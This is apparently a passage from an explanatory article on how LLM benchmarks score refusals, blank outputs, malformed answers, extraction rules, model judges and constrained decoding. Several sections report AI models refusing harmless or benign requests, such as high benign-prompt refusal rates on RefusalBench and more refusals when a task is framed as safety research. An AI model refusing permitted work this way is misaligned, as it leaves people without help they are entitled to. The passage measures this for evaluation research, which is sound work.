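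This scheme's weakness is that it recognizes refusals only by their stop codes. If Sonnet had written "I'd rather not compare medical claims", the response would have counted as malformed. Some of the 168 malformed responses may be refusals of this kind, so 22.4% is best read as an upper limit on Sonnet's formatting failures. Abstentions are also counted as malformed. On the factual accuracy task, Sonnet answered "UNCLEAR" four times out of 500, which accounts for its entire malformed rate of 0.8%.

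The prompt also caused some of the malformed answers. Sonnet gave malformed answers in 32.7% of one set of calls and 12.2% of the other, which worded the same instructions differently. Two of the five instructions for this task did not make clear that the answer had to be a single letter. *JudgeSense* therefore does not treat Sonnet's low agreement on the task as evidence that rewording changed its judgment.

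### Rewording can cause a refusal

Dropping refused questions is risky in studies of wording because, as *JudgeSense* warns, a new wording can itself cause a refusal. The published counts give an estimate of how often this happened to Sonnet. Its 1,000 calls form 500 pairs, each with the same content under two wordings, and refusals made 130 pairs impossible to compare. There were 249 refusals, so Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 of these pairs and only one in the other 11. In those 11 pairs, about 2% of the total, rewording coincided with a change in whether Sonnet answered. Its refusals therefore depended far more on the passages, which were identical within each pair, than on the instructions. Without assumptions about how Sonnet would have answered, the 130 missing pairs still leave its agreement score uncertain by 26 points.

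More extensive rewording seems to have a larger effect. In a second run of *The LALA Benchmark*, each model was given up to ten reworded versions of each of 222 questions, and the provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 47 of the 2,131 prompts. Three questions were blocked in every version, which explains at most 30 of the blocks. At least 17 blocks were therefore on questions that got through in another version. Some of this may be chance, since the filter may also depend on the model's response, which can vary between attempts. Some rewording also changed the content of the questions. For example, one version of a question about an altered passage from Kant added a question about what qualifies as a natural purpose.

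*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment with four Claude and Gemini models. The models had to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe text of similar length and technical level. Adding "for AI safety research" to the instructions made some of them refuse more often, even though the stated purpose was harmless and the task had not changed.

An evaluator who compares prompts should therefore publish the refusal rate for each wording. *JudgeSense* also counts the pairs in which exactly one of the two wordings led to a refusal. This count shows how often refusals changed with the wording, which an average refusal rate can hide if a new wording adds refusals on some questions and removes them on others.

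### Blank responses that nobody could explain

*The LALA Benchmark*, published in October 2026, tested 17 models on 236 questions. In the main run, 41 of the 4,012 responses were blank. A second run, with reworded questions, had 860 failures in 36,227 responses.

| Model | Blank, main run | Failed, reworded run | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 | 0 | Blank text, cause unknown |
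| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 0 | 757 | Token numbers without a readable answer |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 47 | Main run unexplained; reworded run blocked by a content filter |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 29 | Main run: two empty responses, four with no answer field |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 | 27 | Main run: no message text |

The reworded run had 860 failures, but only 47 were logged as content filtering, so counting every failure as a refusal would have been wrong. Most of the others came from Ministral Reasoning, which output token numbers that had not been turned into text. That looks like a software fault, unrelated to the model's willingness to answer.

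Fable 5's six blanks in the main run are harder to classify. *The LALA Benchmark* could not confirm whether the filter caused them, because the records don't include a reason. The filter is an obvious possibility, because Fable 5 failed on 2.5% of the questions in the main run, close to the 2.2% in the reworded run, where every failure was a block. One of the six questions is the Kant passage, into which the question's author had inserted the word "genome", and a filter for dangerous biology could plausibly react to that. But another asks for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous", and it is not clear why a filter would block it.

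Saving the stop code for each response would probably have shown whether the six blanks were refusals. Without it, evaluators should list them as unexplained rather than count them as refusals.

### Did the model refuse, or the filter?

Even when a response is clearly a refusal, the evaluator may not know what produced it. *JudgeSense* attributes Sonnet's refusals to that judge's safety behavior, but it identified them by a code from the provider. The passages about Covid-19 may have triggered Anthropic's biology filter, in which case the refusals are weak evidence about Sonnet itself. The difference matters because a provider can change a filter overnight without retraining the model.

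The biology test *RefusalBench* found very large differences between systems. It has 141 research prompts in 47 groups. Each group contains a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version of a similar task, where dual-use means that the work could also help someone cause harm. In May 2026, refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. (A different paper with the same name, from 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are inadequate. That is abstention, not refusal.)

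The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of 6 to 78 in an analysis that allows for the small number of models. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to how users reach the models rather than to the models themselves, mainly because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals received the same reason label, "safety policy". This suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case decisions.

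That explanation is plausible, but the labels alone don't prove it, because a model trained to decline with a stock sentence would also produce uniform refusals. To tell which caused them, an evaluator would need the stop codes or a way to run the same model without the filter. Companies other than Anthropic also have models with high refusal rates. Among nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, the share of benign prompts refused ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

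The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, treats refusals by the API (the interface through which software reaches a model) separately from refusals by the model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to the refusals. It tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with their filters in place, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local machines without any safety filter. This is meant to reproduce what a determined attacker could use, since an attacker can download an open model and leave the filter out.

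The arrangement makes sense for that purpose, but it means that the ranking compares filtered systems with unfiltered models, so a proprietary model may score higher only because of its filter. Distinguishing API refusals from model refusals helps, but it cannot fully isolate the model's own behavior. Suppose that a filter blocks 70 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 24 of the 30 that reach it. The system has refused 94% of all requests, and the model has refused 80% of those it received, but these were the requests that the filter rated least suspicious. The model could refuse a larger share of the other 70 because they are more blatant, or a smaller share if its maker relied on the filter to stop them.

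## How many correct answers are lost because of their format?

A badly formatted response, unlike a refusal, may contain the right answer. The number of right answers lost this way depends on the test, the model and the marking program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers, programs that mark a model's answers as right or wrong during training. Similar programs mark many benchmarks. In one of the studies, checkers with fixed rules rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers to mathematics questions on average, and 42 to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. The loss for a single model on a single test can be close to zero or close to 100%.

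Even when a marking program can extract an answer, it may fail to match it with the key, for example because the response has "7.00" and the key has "7". The program then records a wrong answer, so a model can have 100% coverage and still lose many marks to formatting.

### The probability of the first token

Some harnesses pick the most probable option instead of reading a written answer. The prompt typically ends with "Answer:", and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters as the next token.

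This method misreads the answers of models that usually begin with a sentence. Suppose such a model gets the influenza question from the first section and assigns 97% to "The", 1.2% to "B" and 0.8% to "C". The harness ignores "The" and records B, although the model would have written "The enzyme is RNA-dependent RNA polymerase, so the answer is C". The method also suits reasoning models badly, because it doesn't let them reason before answering.

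Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one benchmark they scored models in two ways, by the probabilities each model gave the answer options and by matching a text pattern in its response. Using probabilities, Google's Gemma 4 led Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by 27 points (86.6% to 59.2%). Using the text pattern, Qwen led by 40 points (85.9% to 45.7%).

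### Fixed text patterns

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five sets of text patterns for extracting answers from the responses of five open reasoning models. In one response, Qwen3 32B ended with the text of its chosen option in a LaTeX box but left out the option's letter. The strictest set found no answer. Another set, which takes the last single letter from A to D, returned "C", the symbol for a unit of measurement in the option's text.

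The choice of rule greatly affected results on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems. The table compares results for Qwen3 32B and a much smaller model, DeepSeek's R1-Llama 8B.

| Extraction rule | Qwen3 32B | R1-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern supplied with the harness | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Flexible pattern supplied with the harness | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Prompt requests a format, rule looks for it | 93.5% | 54.8% |
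| Broad set of "answer is" phrases | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Model restates its answer | 95.0% | 76.0% |

With the flexible pattern, the smaller model appears to be ahead by 36 points. Under every other rule it is behind. (The third rule changes the prompt, so those responses are not the same as the others.)

Even when a pattern finds the right text, an overly strict matching rule can reject it. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the same responses from Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when the whole response had to equal the answer key and 80.0% when it only had to begin with it.

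Another test in the audit requires models to identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw. The program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 responses, both of which were correct. Gemma's strict accuracy was therefore 0.2%, while its accuracy on answered questions, which this benchmark reports, was 100%. With a standardized prompt and a second model marking the responses, Gemma scored 70.9%.

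### Symbolic comparison of mathematical results

Checking mathematical answers takes more than pattern matching, because one number or formula can be written in many ways. A symbolic checker extracts the answer, converts it into an algebraic expression, simplifies it and tests whether it equals the reference answer, and any of these steps can fail.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had all these problems on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end each answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of what went wrong.

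| Step | Answer | Result under the old program |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | "So it's 1/9" | No answer found |
| Convert | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read as 0 |
| Compare | k = 1, where the key is 1 | Not equal |
| Compare | 0.333333, where the key is 1/3 | Not equal |

In February 2025 the company switched to Math-Verify, its own more flexible checker, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek models gained so much because they usually put their answers in \boxed{}, which the old program couldn't read. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems.

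Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. In the overall ranking, which includes other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face did not report how many of the newly credited answers people had checked, so part of the gain could come from wrong answers that the new program accepts. The boxed answers, at least, are a clear case of correct answers that the old program did not credit.

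Math-Verify also has problems with format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and checked whether four marking programs still accepted them. Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle.

| Program | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
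| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

In Math-Verify's default setting, 93% of these failures came from spaces and punctuation, and few came from difficult algebra. A full stop after a correct answer could be enough to have it rejected. The program in the second row crashed on about an eighth of the answers but accepted all the rest. Real responses contain these variations less often than the test did, and Xin does not estimate how much any model's benchmark score would change.

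*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of faulty benchmark questions, found similar errors. The researchers assumed that a model that does well on most of a test should usually do well on any one question, so a question that breaks this pattern may be faulty. They ranked questions by how badly they fit the pattern, and experts reviewed the worst 50 from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the most faults, the experts found flaws in 84% of the 50.

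One GSM8K question asked for a price in dollars, and the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question itself wrote prices with two decimals. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes another case, where the key was "$5" and the program marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. When Truong and colleagues had a model and then people review the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and 93% of those had problems with the marking rather than with the question or key.

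*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that grading programs with fixed rules accepted 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a smaller share than from weaker models. The stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and easier to misjudge. On one difficult set of problems, the programs accepted 78% of the correct answers.

*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based program had marked wrong and concluded that 38.5% were correct. The program had rejected these mainly because of differences in language, formatting and notation. The share of all correct answers that were lost could be much smaller, because the 38.5% is a share of rejected responses only.

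### A second model as extractor or judge

A second model can read responses in formats that no pattern covers. It can act as an extractor, which finds the answer for a program to compare with the answer key, or as a judge, which is given the key and decides whether the response is correct.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared three methods with human readers. They gave a multiple-choice exam to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of prompt. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each response chose, or that it made no valid choice. The table shows agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

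| Method | No format requested | Reasoning requested | Format requested | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 74.7 | Not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Extractor model, xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt requested a format, patterns and the extractor did almost as well as people. When it asked for reasoning, agreement fell by 13.6 points for patterns and 8.7 for the extractor, but by only 1.7 among people. The reasoned responses were therefore still quite clear, and the programs were at fault. (Requesting a format can have costs of its own, which the next section takes up.)

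The extractor's typical mistake was to return an option when human readers saw no valid choice. One question asked on which continent most Venus figurines have been found. The model's reasoning pointed to Europe (option A), but its last line was "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers treated such contradictions as invalid. Under strict accuracy, the extractor's mistake affects the score only when the option it returns happens to be correct.

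Models used as judges can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges tend to be too lenient, though they list exceptions.

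*LazyMem* (2026), which compares ways of giving AI agents a long-term memory, is an exception. People checked the judge's 3,768 decisions on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The judge was wrong 294 times, and in 293 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer, which lowered the average score by almost 8 points. On a second memory test, the judge rejected 18 correct answers and accepted 16 wrong ones.

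Changing the judge can change a score more than changing the model being tested. Jo and colleagues had several models judge answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Qwen3 32B's answers scored 3.1% when Qwen3 32B was the judge and 93.9% when R1-Llama 8B was. When people checked 100 responses for each judge, they found that the Qwen judge had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers and the Llama judge had accepted 64 wrong ones. Both judges were small open models using a prompt written for other judges, so the result shows the risk of using an untested judge but doesn't estimate how much a good judge would distort scores.

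A judge can also be more accurate for some models than for others. *U-MATH* (2024), a university mathematics test, found that judges generally marked solutions by Llama models more accurately than those by Qwen models. Adding questions does not average out these errors, because they affect one model more than the other throughout the test.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose a simpler way to use a second call. The harness sends the original question and the full response back to the model, with reasoning turned off, and adds "Answer:" at the end. The model then gives a short answer, which a program can read from the option probabilities or by matching a simple pattern.

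On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this raised all five models' scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each. Qwen3 32B rose from 82.1% to 87.1% and overtook Qwen3 14B, which rose from 83.8% to 85.0%. Jo and colleagues find the new order more believable because larger models of the same family usually do better, which is reasonable but weak evidence. Their human check provides stronger evidence. People read the reasoning in 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed and found that the restated answer matched it far more often than the extracted one.

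The results for GSM8K were less impressive. When the methods disagreed, the restated answer was right in 16.3% of cases and the extracted answer in 6.1%, so usually neither was right.

Jo and colleagues also had other models restate the answers, which lets us check whether the second call gives the model another attempt at the question. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters restated Qwen3 32B's answers, the score was 86.3%, nearly the same as when Qwen3 32B restated its own. A model that small could not have solved most of the questions, so it must have been reading the answers from Qwen3 32B's responses.

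R1-Llama 8B scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3 8B restated them. Qwen3 8B may have supplied some of the extra correct answers itself. Jo and colleagues recommend having the tested model restate its own answers, which avoids this problem but does not solve truncation. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses stopped before the reasoning was finished, and the second call produces an answer for these too, though it may only be a guess.

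### Which habits cost marks

Long answers can lose marks even when the model follows the requested format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. It compared the marks given by matching text patterns with those from a model judge that agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. It also separated the marks lost because the program found no answer from those lost when it compared the answer with the answer key.

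| Model and type of test | Change in score | No answer found | Comparison with key | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13 down |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | 2 down |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | 18 down |
| Gemma 3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 6 up |

Gemma 3 27B wrote the required line almost every time and still lost nearly 29 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers. The tests with passages were scored by how much the wording of the answer overlapped with the key, so extra words lowered the score. If the key is "1969" and the model writes "Final answer: The first landing took place in July 1969", the overlap is small.

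Llama 3 70B left out or changed the required line in more than 60% of its mathematics responses. It lost 29 points this way, so fewer than half of these responses seem to have been correct. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a badly formatted answer was otherwise correct.

The rank changes depend on how the other models score. Gemma 3 27B fell only two places because most models lost many points on the same tests, while Gemma 3 4B climbed six places with almost no change in its own score.

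A model loses marks on correct answers when the grading program expects a different notation from the one the model usually uses. DeepSeek's boxes and the two decimals in "$7.00" are examples, and both are normal ways to write an answer. Models from one family tend to use the same notation, so a single rule missing from the program can lower the scores of the whole family.

A model that revises its answer risks being marked wrong, because some programs extract the first version and others the last. From the response "The answer is B. But influenza makes no DNA, so the answer is C," the patterns used by Molfese and colleagues would return B, the first match, while those used by Jo and colleagues would return C, the last. Taking the last match can also give the wrong answer when a model answers first and explains afterwards. For example, a rule that takes the last single letter returns B from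 "The answer is C. A retrovirus would need B."

The extraction rule may not match the instructions about where the model should put its answer. In a test of how well models rate software vulnerabilities, the model is told to give its rating on the last line, but the published program takes the last rating anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues found that these two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a rating.

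### How far rankings move

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues showed in early 2024, in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, that small changes to popular multiple-choice tests could change a leaderboard. Changes such as reordering the options or selecting the answer by a different method moved some models by up to eight places.

Later studies have found larger shifts and traced more of them to marking alone. Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places among 36 models when the same responses were marked differently. Jo and colleagues showed that marking affects reasoning models too. Under the strictest rule on MMLU, the smallest of three Qwen3 models came first.

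The cybersecurity audit shows that the problem persists in models from 2026. Berriche and colleagues reran all eight benchmarks with standardized prompts, output limits and marking. All ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, and Gemma 4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark. These shifts have several causes, because the rerun changed the prompts and limits as well as the marking. But the researchers also resampled the questions 5,000 times and found that chance in the choice of questions could not explain the larger shifts.

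According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards. This widely quoted change probably had nothing to do with format. Stanford HAI mentions it right after the "5 dollars" example, which makes it easy to assume that a better marking program was responsible. But the revision that the paper cites, from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), removed ambiguous questions and corrected wrong answer keys, and did not deal with marking problems. When nearly every strong model has mastered a test, so few genuine errors separate the models that a few bad questions are enough to reorder them.

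### Marks for answers the model did not give

Lenient marking can cause the opposite error by giving credit when the model has not answered. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark limited responses to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request returned an error message. The marking program searched these messages for option letters, found some that matched the key, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

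Unfinished reasoning produces many more undeserved marks. Jo and colleagues examined responses in which Qwen3 8B had not finished reasoning. The rule that takes the last single letter found a letter to count as the answer in about 96% of them, and 42% of the responses were marked correct. Some of these letters may have been the option the model would have chosen, but the rule cannot distinguish those from options the model had only mentioned. For R1-Llama 8B, a similar rule marked 27% of unfinished responses correct, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

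Numerical tolerance can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. One program tested by Xin accepts an answer x for a key k if

$$\frac{|x - k|}{|k|} \le 10^{-4}$$

This is meant to allow for rounding. When the key is 500, an answer of 501 has a relative error of 0.002 and the program rejects it, but when the key is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 has a relative error of exactly 0.0001 and the program accepts it. In the test, it accepted every answer that was off by one if the key was at least 10,000 and rejected the rest. The other three programs rejected all the off-by-one answers.

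An extractor model may even solve the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote ambiguous responses that chose no option and gave them to two versions of the extractor xFinder. With one type of response, the larger version returned an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were correct. Random guessing would give 25%, so the extractor was evidently using its own knowledge. About 40% of responses of this type would have been marked correct even though they contained no answer. The smaller version also returned options, but they were correct about as often as random guesses.

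These responses were designed to mislead the extractor, and few real ones are so empty. Models used as judges have similar weaknesses, however. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon, and others that contained only an opening phrase typical of reasoning, with no answer after it. The average acceptance rate across such empty responses was 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. An evaluator can test a judge for this weakness before using it by including blank and meaningless responses among those to be marked.

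## When is following the format part of the task?

A correct answer can lose marks because the marking program is too strict or because the model ignored a clear instruction about format. The right score is less obvious in the second case.

A practical reason to give badly formatted answers a zero is that much of what language models write goes to other programs, which often cannot use a response in the wrong form. An invoice system needs JSON that parses, and a programmer needs a patch that applies. If a model often breaks the format, a score that ignores this would mislead anyone who wants to build such a system. The penalty also seems fair, since every model got the same instruction.

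The case against treating format as part of the task is that people take a mathematics score to measure mathematics and a medical score to measure medical knowledge. If part of the gap between two models' scores comes from where they put a box or a full stop, the scores mislead people about which model is better at the subject.

### Three correct answers in the wrong form

Suppose an arithmetic test asks how many legs three spiders have and tells the model to answer in digits, but the model writes "twenty-four". The answer should get the mark because the arithmetic is right and anyone can read it. A spreadsheet could not use the answer, but the test isn't meant to measure whether a model can fill in spreadsheets.

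*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to call math.gcd, a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model picks the right function and numbers but labels them "function_name" and "parameters", while the scoring program requires "name" and "arguments". Strict scoring marks the call wrong. This is defensible, because software that requires the same labels would also reject the call. But a developer could fix all such calls with a few lines of code that rename the fields, and could not fix calls to the wrong function that way.

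The third example is a correct code fix in a patch that does not apply. A patch contains lines to remove, lines to add and usually some unchanged lines that show where the change belongs. If the file has "total = price * quantity" and the patch has "total = price\*quantity", the program that applies patches may not find the line and reject the whole patch. The argument for a zero is strongest here, because the task was to change the file and the file is unchanged. Even so, many coding tools would return an error message and let the model try again, so a test that allows only one attempt can exaggerate how much the mistake matters in practice.

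Giving every model the same instruction doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the instruction may match the format one model usually produces and conflict with another's. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on 300 function-calling tasks. They scored each response twice, first strictly and then with a program that accepts common alternative field names but still rejects a wrong function or a missing argument.

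Qwen3 4B, a small open model, had a strict score of 42.0%. Adding an instruction that spelled out the field names raised its strict score by 20.3 points, but the model made fewer correct calls. Its lenient score, which accepts alternative names, fell by 9.0 points. The lenient score can never be below the strict one, so it must have been at least 62.3% with the instruction and at least 71.3% without it. At least 29% of the model's original responses were therefore correct calls with the wrong field names.

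### What coding and tool-use benchmarks do

Aider is a program that uses a language model to edit code. Its benchmark has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets two attempts at each exercise and receives the failed tests after the first. Aider publishes the share of exercises solved and, separately, the share in which the model followed the required edit format. When a model makes a malformed edit, Aider describes the mistake and prompts the model for a corrected copy.

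The table shows some results from Aider's leaderboard in mid-2025. All five models had to write their changes as diffs, which contain only the changed parts of a file.

| Model | Solved | Correct format | Malformed responses | Exercises affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 79.6% | 95.1% | 11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 55.1% | 99.6% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 45.3% | 64.4% | 85 | 80 |
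| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.4% | 92.4% | 62 | 17 |
| ChatGPT-4o (February 2025) | 27.1% | 93.3% | 21 | 15 |

The March version of ChatGPT-4o broke the format far more often than the February version, in more than a third of the exercises, but it solved many more of them. It gave 85 malformed responses in 80 exercises, so at least 75 of those exercises had only one. That suggests it usually got the format right when asked again. GPT-4.1 mini broke the format in only 17 exercises but averaged nearly four malformed responses in each, so the error messages helped it much less.

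These figures don't show how many exercises a model failed because it broke the format. The March version of ChatGPT-4o failed 123 exercises and broke the format in 80, but the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 80.

Aider also gives different models different instructions. It uses the edit format that works best for each popular model, and it has lesser-known models rewrite the whole file, which is the easiest format but uses many tokens. A model that scores 100% for format by rewriting whole files has therefore taken an easier test than o3, which scored 95.1%.

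Some entries on the leaderboard combine two models, one to work out the solution and one to write the edits. With GPT-4.1 as its editor, o3 had no malformed responses and solved 82.7% of the exercises, 3.1 points more than it did alone. DeepSeek R1 gained 7.1 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its editor. Part of these gains may come from the second model correcting mistakes in the code, so they don't measure exactly how many points the first model had lost to formatting.

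OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* later reported a record 88% on the same exercises. Steel.dev's copy of the leaderboard lists GPT-5's format figure as 91.6%, lower than DeepSeek V3's.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Its scoring method converts each call into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and compares it with the expected one, so differences in spacing don't affect the score (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). *Notation Matters* (2026), which tests compact alternatives to JSON on the benchmark, notes that this method also avoids the cost and variability of a model judge.

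BFCL can run a model in two modes, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains. In prompt mode, the harness describes the functions in ordinary text and parses the call from the model's written response, so a wrong field name can lower the score. In native mode, the server that runs the model converts its output into a standard call, and a faulty parser on the server can cause a failure. Comparing one model in prompt mode with another in native mode therefore partly compares the software around them.

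A guide to the benchmark's code by jonathanding gives the weights in version 4. Agentic tasks, which involve web search and memory, make up 40% of the total score, and conversations with several turns make up 30%. Two groups of simpler calls make up 10% each, as does a set of questions that no available function can answer. The benchmark also tests how sensitive models are to changes in format. It reports this result separately from the total score, although malformed calls in the other tests still lose marks.

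One encoding fault can change the outcome of a comparison. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gave 14 models 309 tasks from BFCL version 4 and had them call functions either in JSON or by writing code. JSON scored slightly higher, 78.6% to 77.0%. But code trailed by 14 points on two groups of tasks that require several calls at once, largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks incorrectly. If code had matched JSON on those two groups, it would have led by about 2 points overall.

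Benchmarks for coding agents usually require a change to an existing project. On SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a code repository and a description of a problem, then must produce a patch. If the patch doesn't apply, the tests run on unchanged code, so the problem stays unsolved even if the intended fix was correct.

The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) run a newer benchmark, Agents on Rails. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 58 successful runs out of 63, and Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 had 57 each. The agents edit files and run tests over many steps, so they can usually notice a failed edit and repeat it, which takes extra time but doesn't make the run fail. A failed edit that the agent doesn't notice could still make the run fail, and only one run separates first place from second.

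### How constrained decoding forces a valid format

Many format errors are avoidable. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the rule for each new token as

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

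Here p is the model's own probability for token x_t after the text so far. The last factor is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the influenza question from the first section requires an answer in the form {"answer": "C"}, with a letter from A to D. After the opening quotation mark, the model assigns 90% to "RNA", the start of the correct enzyme's name, 6% to "B" and 4% to "C". The software blocks "RNA" because it is not one of the four letters. This raises B to 60% and C to 40%, so the most likely result is {"answer": "B"}. That output is valid but wrong, although the model would probably have named the right enzyme without the restriction.

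The method checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it guarantees the form of a finished response but not its content. A response that reaches the output limit may still end in the middle of the JSON. Some providers also offer a weaker setting, often called JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, so a call with "function_name" instead of "name" would pass.

A strict format can also prevent a model from reporting a problem. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* describes a program that extracts data from photographs of receipts. If someone submits a picture of an elephant, the model should be able to reply that it isn't a receipt, but it can't if the format only has fields for shop, items and prices. On a benchmark, a format like this can turn refusals and abstentions into wrong answers. Coverage then rises to nearly 100%, and readers can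 no longer tell from the log which questions the model would have declined.

### Do format instructions make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, but sometimes did better on classification tasks, in which they choose from a fixed list. It suggests that a strict format helps with classification by limiting the possible answers.

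The largest loss was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B solved about 70% of these puzzles in ordinary language and fewer than 10% in JSON mode. *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal by Kurt from .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding, gives a simpler explanation. The JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. With a proper prompt and constrained decoding, the model solved 77% in JSON, compared with 73% without the constraint. On two other reasoning tasks, the constraint made no difference or helped slightly.

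Kurt has a commercial interest in this result, but Castillo reran the tests independently and confirmed it for Llama 3 8B in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024). Castillo also ran the tasks on GPT-4o-mini. Two showed little difference, but on a task about tracking shuffled objects, the model scored 95.1% in ordinary language and 89.8% with constrained JSON. The gap grew to 27 points when the prompt included three worked examples. The original experiment was flawed, but its conclusion held for at least one model and task.

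Molfese and colleagues found that a much lighter requirement, writing a line such as "Answer: C", lowered scores less. When an extractor model read the answers, their eight small models scored 1.7 points higher on average without this instruction than with it, and 2.5 points higher in science and mathematics. The instruction made little difference in the humanities. It makes answers easier to extract but can discourage the reasoning that leads to them.

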